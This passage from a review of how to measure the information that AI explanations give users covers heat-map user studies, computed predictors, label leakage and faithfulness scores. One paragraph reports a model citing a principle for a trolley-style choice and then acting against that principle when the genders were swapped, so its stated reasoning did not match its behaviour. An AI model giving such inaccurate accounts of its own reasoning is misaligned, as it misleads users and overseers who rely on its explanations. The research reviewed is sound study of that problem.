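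| Decisions predicted correctly | No explanation | Pictures and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| When the classifier was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| When the classifier was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Overall | 49.8% | 55.0% |

The explanations made participants expect mistakes more often, which helped because the classifier made so many. If the same rates applied to a classifier that was right 80% of the time, the explanations would lower participants' overall accuracy from about 75% to 72%. They would make no difference to overall accuracy if the classifier were right 64% of the time.

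Accuracy and information give different results here. A participant who recognizes the object and predicts that the classifier chose the true label is predicting that the classifier was right. With the 80% classifier, the mutual information between that prediction and whether the classifier was right would rise from about 0.022 to 0.029 bits. Participants would be slightly better at telling correct decisions from wrong ones, but would expect too many mistakes.

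In the full experiment, with 631 participants, heat maps mainly helped people predict the classifier's mistakes, especially in familiar categories. A person who knows what a barn looks like can see when the heat map highlights something else. The selected pictures mainly helped people predict correct decisions in unfamiliar categories, such as similar breeds of terrier.

The method could be risky for users who can already see the decision. It selects pictures that lead a learner to the classifier's label, whether or not that label is correct. When the classifier is wrong, it might select the pictures that make the mistake most convincing.

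### Predicting how an explanation will change beliefs

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, turned belief projection into a formula. They used the answers of people who saw no explanation as the prior, the belief before the evidence. They then assumed that people compare the heat map with the one they would have drawn themselves to justify each label. By Bayes' theorem,

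P(label | map) = P(map | label) × P(label) / P(map),

where P(map) is the sum of P(map | label) × P(label) over the two possible labels.

The probability of a heat map given a label, P(map | label), is proportional to exp(−λ(1 − s)), where s is the similarity between the map and the regions that other participants marked for that label, and λ controls how quickly the probability falls as similarity decreases. Suppose that without an explanation, 27% of people expect the classifier to choose "quill" and 73% expect "toaster". The heat map has a similarity of 0.8 to the regions marked for "quill" and 0.4 to those marked for "toaster". If λ is 5, the map is exp(2), or 7.4, times as probable given "quill" as given "toaster", and the predicted share of people who expect "quill" after seeing the map rises to 73%.

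The researchers tested the theory on 89 photographs, 59 of which the classifier had misclassified. In the main task, 41 people saw no explanation and 46 saw heat maps. Without explanations, people expected the classifier to choose the true label 73% of the time. Heat maps raised the share of people who correctly predicted the classifier's decision by an average of 8 percentage points per photograph, but lowered it on 33 of the 89. Across photographs, the theory's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's success. Part of that correlation comes from the prior, but the full formula predicted people's answers significantly better than the prior alone.

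This design resembles measuring information gain relative to users who saw no explanation. In the example, if the classifier's output was "quill", the gain would be log₂(0.73/0.27), or 1.4 bits. However, this would be a gain in information about the classifier's output, and the researchers did not calculate it. The percentages are also shares of people rather than beliefs that people stated.

The theory could help designers find misleading heat maps before showing them to users. Designers would still need people to mark the important regions of each photograph, and the researchers have tested the theory only on predicting the classifier's output.

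### Learning the classifier's rule

An explanation that reveals the classifier's output can raise prediction scores without teaching anyone how the classifier works. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by hiding the explanations during the test. They recruited 1,150 people, with about 30 in each group after exclusions. Participants studied five photographs with the classifier's decisions, then predicted its decisions on seven new ones, and repeated this twice with other photographs. Some also saw explanations, in the form of heat maps, while studying. A control group saw maps of the visually striking parts of each picture, made without the classifier.

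The table shows how many decisions people predicted correctly in the last round, for two of the six methods tested.

| | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heat map | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Map made without the classifier | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |

The classifier relied on the background to tell huskies from wolves, and Grad-CAM helped people discover this. SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the picture, helped significantly with both the huskies and the leaves. None of the six methods helped with the foxes, which belonged to two similar species. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heat map can show that the ears matter, but not which feature of the ears matters. They also found that standard computed faithfulness scores did not predict which methods would help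 people.

Utility, the measure used in these experiments, is the accuracy of people who studied the explanations divided by the accuracy of people who didn't, combined over the three rounds. Grad-CAM scored 1.34 on the husky and wolf task. Utility scores aren't comparable between tasks, because when accuracy without explanations is 78.6%, explanations can't raise it by a factor of more than 1.27. If the classifier's two decisions were equally common and equally easy to predict, Grad-CAM raised the information in people's last-round predictions from about 0.05 to 0.37 bits.

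Knowing the rule would help a user judge decisions about huskies more than decisions about the leaves, which came from two plant families that most people can't tell apart.

Baer and colleagues tested how accurate a heat map has to be for people to learn a classifier's rule. Their simulated AI classified a line chart by whether one stretch of it contained a peak or a valley. The highlights showed where that stretch was but not which of the two it contained. When the highlights covered the right stretch completely, people correctly predicted 69.0% of the decisions. That fell to 62.5% with 85% overlap, 54.4% with 70%, and 52.5% with 55%, which is close to guessing.

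Individual results varied widely around these averages. Even with perfect highlights, some participants predicted very well while others did little better than guessing. Some of the accurate participants named the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was using. The simulated AI never made a mistake, so predicting its output was the same as finding the true class. The experiment therefore can't show whether the highlights would help people notice errors.

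In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) applied the same approach to written explanations. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes/no question and predicted its answer to an altered version of the question. They were more accurate when they also saw the model's explanation of its first answer. Such explanations could help someone anticipate the model's behaviour even when the model is wrong, because a reader can use a false belief in an explanation to predict further wrong answers.

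### A simple alternative to explanations

People can also learn about a classifier by looking at its decisions. *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) tested two explanation methods against a grid of 50 pictures sorted by the classifier's output, from very certain of one category to very certain of the other. The pictures showed two kinds of animal built from blocks, which differed in leg position. The researchers also distributed colour and block shape unevenly between the two kinds, so the classifier learned to use them.

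Participants judged whether each of five attributes mattered to the classifier. Of the 240 who completed the study, the researchers analysed 192.

| Correct judgements | Sorted pictures | Counterfactual pictures | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five attributes | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |
| Leg position | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |

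The counterfactual pictures helped people notice that leg position and colour mattered, but they also changed the background slightly, which led some people to think the background mattered too. Overall, people did not do significantly better with them than with the sorted pictures. The concept method highlighted regions that the network treated as similar, and people who used it did worse than if they had guessed. Many expected an important attribute to be highlighted completely and consistently. Colour and shape also occupy the same region, so a highlight couldn't distinguish them.

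The sorted pictures are a demanding baseline because they show what people can learn from the decisions alone. But the task measured knowledge of the classifier's general behavior, so it can't show how well people would judge individual decisions.

### Information power

Matarese, Rea and colleagues (2025), in *How informative is your XAI?*, propose measuring how many rules people learn from an AI system that explains its advice. People with no knowledge of a task practise it, and can ask the system what it would do and why. They then do the task alone and take a test. The information power of the system for one person is

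IP = a × Σ γⱼ × (rules learned about feature j / all rules about feature j),

where a is the model's accuracy and the weights γⱼ add up to 1. Suppose the model is 90% accurate and there are two equally weighted features. Someone who learned three of the four rules about the first feature and one of the two about the second would give the system a score of 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5), or 0.56.

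The score runs from 0 to 1 and isn't in bits. It also has no baseline, so the system gets credit for rules that people would have discovered without it. The paper illustrates the method with a simulated nuclear power plant but reports no results from participants.

An experiment with the same kind of power plant shows why the baseline matters. In *Let people fail!* (Matarese, Rea and colleagues, 2024), 44 people learned to run the plant with help from a computer or a humanoid robot, which gave one of two kinds of explanation. Another 11 people learned without help. On the final test, the unassisted group did significantly better than three of the four assisted groups. They had also tried more actions and caused more breakdowns during practice.

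The groups were small, and some assisted participants were in Germany while the self-taught group was in Italy. But any assisted group that learned some rules would get a positive information power score, even if its members learned less than they would have on their own. Subtracting the self-taught group's score would reveal that loss.

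## Computed measures that stand in for human users

User studies are slow and costly, so some researchers replace the user with a program and calculate how much information the explanation gives the program. The program can quickly assign a probability to each of thousands of decisions.

The general recipe has four steps:

1. Collect decisions already known to be right or wrong, together with their explanations.
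2. Train or prompt a predictor to give the probability that each decision is correct, without the explanation.
3. Do the same with the explanation.
4. Subtract the first average log score from the second.

Let x be the input, ŷ the decision, e the explanation, c whether the decision was correct, and q the predictor's probability. The gain on one decision is

log₂( q(c | x, ŷ, e) / q(c | x, ŷ) ).

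This is information gain with q in place of a user's belief. None of the studies below calculates exactly this quantity. Each leaves out the input or the decision, predicts something other than correctness, or counts right answers instead of taking log scores.

The result applies to people only if the predictor starts with similar knowledge, extracts similar information from the explanation, and makes similar mistakes. Matching what people extract is especially hard. An ideal predictor, like an ideal user, would gain nothing from an explanation computed from the input and the decision, but a weaker one could gain a lot, so the measured gain depends on which predictor the researchers choose.

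A user can take a helpful explanation as evidence for the opposite conclusion and lose information, but a predictor trained on the outcomes would learn what each kind of explanation indicates and gain information from the same display. A trained predictor therefore shows what a user might gain after long practice with feedback. A prompted language model has not been trained on those outcomes, so a bad explanation can mislead it, though not necessarily in the way it would mislead a person.

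### Information in text explanations

In *Measuring Information in Text Explanations*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2023) calculate an explanation's relevance, which is its mutual information with the input, I(X; E), and its predictive informativeness, which is its mutual information with the label, I(Y; E).

The researchers used pairs of sentences labelled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Some explanations consisted of the words that people had marked as important. ChatGPT wrote the others from a prompt containing both sentences and the correct label, followed by "because". Embedding models then turned each explanation into a list of at least 1,024 numbers.

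To estimate relevance, the researchers tested how well a program could match inputs with their explanations within a batch. For predictive informativeness, they used the method described above, comparing a predictor that estimated label probabilities from the explanation with a baseline that estimated them from random noise. The result was the difference between their average log scores.

The results were reported in nats and are converted here to bits (1 nat is 1.44 bits). With OpenAI's embeddings, relevance was 4.9 bits for the marked words and 4.2 bits for ChatGPT's text, while informativeness was within 0.005 bits of zero for both. With embeddings from RoBERTa, an older language model, informativeness was 0.015 bits for the marked words and 0.046 bits for ChatGPT's text. If the three labels were equally common, the maximum informativeness would be 1.58 bits.

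These values are surprisingly low, since ChatGPT was defending a label it had been given, and a person reading its reasons could probably often tell which label they supported. Zhu and Rudzicz suggest that the numbers in an embedding are highly correlated, which limits how much information they can carry. The predictors may also have been too weak. Either way, the predictors look like poor substitutes for a human reader. Relevance also depended on the embedding, and with RoBERTa it was below 0.1 bits for both kinds of explanation.

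An explanation can have high relevance without helping the user. With two of the three embeddings, overlap with the input in wording and meaning accounted for 57% to 60% of the variation in relevance for ChatGPT's text. An explanation that copied the whole input would have the highest possible relevance but give the user no new information.

The study also gave ChatGPT the correct label instead of a classifier's decision, which could be wrong. In normal use, ChatGPT would receive the classifier's decision and write reasons for it even if it was a mistake. Zhu and Rudzicz compared their measures with ratings from another language model. They warn against treating those ratings as ground truth and leave human judges to future work.

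### Highlights that show where an answer came from

Sun's thesis, which contains the fact-checking experiment described earlier, also measures information in highlighted words. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) first presented this analysis in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*.

Suppose a language model has learned that the football club Newport County is based in Newport, but a passage supplied with the question places the club in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it used the passage, and if it answers "Newport", it used its memory. A highlighting method gives every word in the passage an importance score. The researchers took the five highest scores, X, and calculated

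I(Y; X) / H(Y),

where Y is the source of the answer, passage or memory. A result of 0.2 means that the scores remove 20% of the uncertainty about the source.

Because this estimate can overfit, they also trained a predictor one example at a time. It predicted the source of each new answer before training on that answer. The result was its average surprisal in bits, which is the average log score with the sign reversed.

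The researchers tested four highlighting methods on five language models and four datasets. When the passage contradicted the model's memory, feature ablation, which masks each word in turn, typically removed about 20% of the uncertainty. MechLight, their own method, removed about 17%. Integrated gradients and a method based on attention weights removed only about 9%, although both had scored well on standard faithfulness tests. All four methods did better when the passage was irrelevant to the question.

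A user who can see the answer and the passage doesn't need this information, because they can look for the answer in the passage. The predictor received five numbers, without the answer, the passage, or the words the numbers belonged to. A person would notice that "Ankara" was highlighted, but probably not that its score was 0.31 instead of 0.27, a difference the predictor could use.

MechLight's result may also depend on how it selects the words it displays. Attention heads are components that determine which words the model draws on. MechLight finds the head that most favoured the answer given and displays the words that head attended to. It may therefore choose different heads for answers from the passage and answers from memory. If those heads usually spread their attention differently, a predictor could identify the answer's source from that difference alone.

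### Training a classifier to be predictable

Instead of explaining a finished classifier, Zhang, Karakasidis and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Empirical Risk Minimization*, train the classifier so that the user finds its output less surprising. They choose the classifier that minimizes

average error + λ H(ŷ | u),

where u is a signal of how the user sees the input, such as a survey answer or a brain measurement. H(ŷ | u) is the uncertainty about the prediction that remains for someone who knows u, and λ sets how much this uncertainty counts. For numerical predictions, the penalty becomes the squared distance between the prediction and the closest multiple of u.

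One experiment involved no users and used tweets that people had rated as appropriate or inappropriate. The signal was whether a tweet contained at least one of the five words most common in inappropriate tweets. The classifier, a decision tree, first checked this signal and then applied at most two more levels of tests. It classified 92.9% of new tweets correctly.

Zhang and colleagues describe this tree as leaving the user at most 2 bits of uncertainty. But a prediction with two possible values has at most 1 bit of entropy, so any classifier of these tweets would meet that limit. The limit kept the tree small, which may have made it easier to follow, but the researchers didn't test this with people. They also didn't report the accuracy of a larger tree, so the effect of the tree's small size on accuracy is unknown.

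Their other experiment shows how the penalty can fail. A model predicted each day's highest temperature at a site in Finland from the lowest. The user signal was the true highest temperature with some noise added, so the simulated user already knew roughly the right answer. According to the paper's formulas, the stricter the limit on uncertainty, the less weight the model gives to the lowest temperature. In the extreme case, it predicts the same average temperature every day, so the user can predict its output perfectly but learns nothing about the weather from it.

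A classifier that always repeats the user's guess would also score perfectly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty can harm accuracy when the user's signal predicts the truth poorly. The user would get no warning, because the classifier would make the same mistakes.

### Language models as observers

A language model can read a written explanation without an embedding or special training. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses this to test how well models explain themselves. In one task, a model read a description of a patient, judged whether the patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. A second model, the observer, then predicted the first model's answer for a similar patient who differed in at most two features, once without the explanation and once with it.

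The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

One study tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, with five observers and 7,000 pairs of questions. Explanations raised the observers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement.

These scores can't be converted into bits without the observers' probabilities. For an observer who is equally sure of every prediction and perfectly calibrated, a rise in accuracy from 50% to 60% gives a score of 20% and provides 0.03 bits. A rise from 70% to 80% gives a score of 33% and provides 0.16 bits, more than five times as much.

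The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. Average scores for the model families fell only from 30–36% to 28–33%, so another model's reasons for the same answer provided about nine tenths of the benefit. The remainder is evidence that a model's explanations contain some information about its own decisions that another model's explanations lack.

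For the ten models with published figures, all five observers made wrong predictions in 6% to 15% of cases after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight toward four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A person who believed the stated principle would have made the same wrong prediction as the observers.

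### Label leakage

An explanation leaks the label if it gives away the decision without adding any other information, as printing the decision's first letter would. With three equally likely labels, a predictor that can't see the decision could gain up to 1.58 bits from such a leak. The heart disease test avoids the simplest kind of leak because the observer sees the original answer both times and has to predict a different one.

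*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) showed how much leakage can distort a comparison. It tested a method from *ConSim* (2025) in which a language model studies a text classifier's decisions and explanations, then predicts the classifier's decisions on new texts. The classifier was wrong on half of the new texts, so a language model that always named the true category would score 50%.

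Some of the language models received only a description of the task and the names of the categories. They still scored above 70% on several datasets, so they matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without any information about the classifier. Perhaps the same ambiguous texts misled both the language models and the classifier. Explanations raised the scores only slightly, and they didn't help one of the four language models.

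The content of the explanations sometimes made no difference to the average score. In one task, which used short biographies to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart, one method associated "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth". Another gave only "Ph.D." and "Professor", as evidence against "dentist". The average score was 71.2% with both methods.

*ConSim* replaces the category names with labels such as "Class_0" to try to make the predictor use the explanations. Poché and colleagues also tested an explanation that only linked each label to its real name, for example "Class_0" to "surgeon". This explanation beat every real method they compared it with, although it contained no information about how the classifier works.

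Yang and colleagues' experiments on belief projection showed that people also tend to answer with the true category when asked what a classifier will choose. So this shortcut alone doesn't make language models unlike people, but scores based on it are a poor measure of the explanations.

Poché and colleagues used models with at most 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning. Stronger models may make better use of explanations, but they can also solve more tasks directly, so explanations have less to add. The researchers recommend using difficult tasks, several predictors and more of the classifier's mistakes, and always including an explanation that only leaks the label. For belief in the decision, a simpler safeguard is to show the predictor the decision in both conditions, with and without the explanation, so that a leaked label adds nothing.

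### Simulated participants and real ones

*ConSim* describes its language models as an approximation that can motivate human studies but can't replace them. It cites work from 2024 in which conclusions from simulated users tended to correlate with those from human studies. Such a correlation could help researchers choose which explanations to test on people, but it doesn't show that a simulated user gains about as many bits as a real one.

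Direct comparisons of simulated users with people have been discouraging. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, compared 30 people with participants simulated by GPT-4o in a task that tested how well algorithms learned a person's preferred writing style. GPT-4o's writing and judgements showed signs of bias and a lack of depth, which kept it from simulating people accurately. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who completed tasks with an AI agent, and calls the simulated users unreliable proxies in its title. Neither study measured belief in a classifier's decision, and current models might do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

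The most useful comparison would give people and language models the same items and check whether the same explanations help or mislead both. Hong and Roth's design allows this, because both groups predicted a model's answers to follow-up questions from its explanations, and people were told not to give their own answers. Similar averages would not be enough. If half of users gained 0.4 bits and the other half lost 0.2, a simulated user who always gained 0.1 would match the average but no individual user.

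### Does a better computed score help people?

Researchers often judge explanations without any predictor, by calculating how faithfully the explanations reflect the classifier. They assume that a higher score means better understanding. Baer and colleagues tested this assumption in their line-chart experiment.

Because the AI was simulated, the researchers knew exactly which part of each chart determined its decision. The deciding peak or valley covered 30 of the chart's 200 points. The line had peaks and valleys of similar size elsewhere, so people needed the highlights to find the right one. The researchers set four levels of correctness by shifting the highlights to one side, which reduced their overlap with the deciding peak or valley.

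The participants were 200 people from Britain and the United States with at least a bachelor's degree, assigned at random to one of the four levels. They predicted the AI's decision on 20 practice charts, seeing the answer after each, and then on 20 test charts without feedback.

| Correctness of highlights | Participants | Correct predictions | Information about the decision (bits) | Participants who named the rule |
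|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 0.107 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 0.046 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 0.006 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 0.002 | 2 |

The values in bits estimate the mutual information between people's predictions and the AI's decisions. They are calculated here from each group's accuracy, assuming that people made mistakes equally often on both classes.

Equal changes in correctness had unequal effects on accuracy. Accuracy fell by 8.1 percentage points between 85% and 70% correctness, but by only 1.9 points between 70% and 55%, where the researchers could rule out a drop of 10 points or more. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Two methods with different faithfulness scores could therefore be equally useful to people.

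With perfect highlights, 23 of the 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 test charts correctly, but only 12 of those 23 could name the rule. The group's average understates what the best participants learned. Someone who is right 90% of the time has 0.53 bits of information about each decision, five times the estimate for the group.

People's ratings of their own understanding fell less than their accuracy. With perfect highlights, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Agreement was still 40% at 70% correctness and 37% at 55% correctness, although people's predictions were barely better than chance at both levels.

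A trained program would probably have done much better than the participants with the poor highlights. Even at 55% correctness, the highlights covered more than half of the relevant stretch, and the rest lay directly beside them. After enough examples, a program could learn to check slightly to the left and right. Most people apparently didn't learn this in 20 practice trials, so a computed measure could find a lot of information in a display that left them guessing. Every group saw highlights, so the study can't show whether the poor ones were useless or misleading. Baer and colleagues published their data and the code that generated the charts, so other researchers could train a predictor on the same task and compare its information in bits with the participants'.
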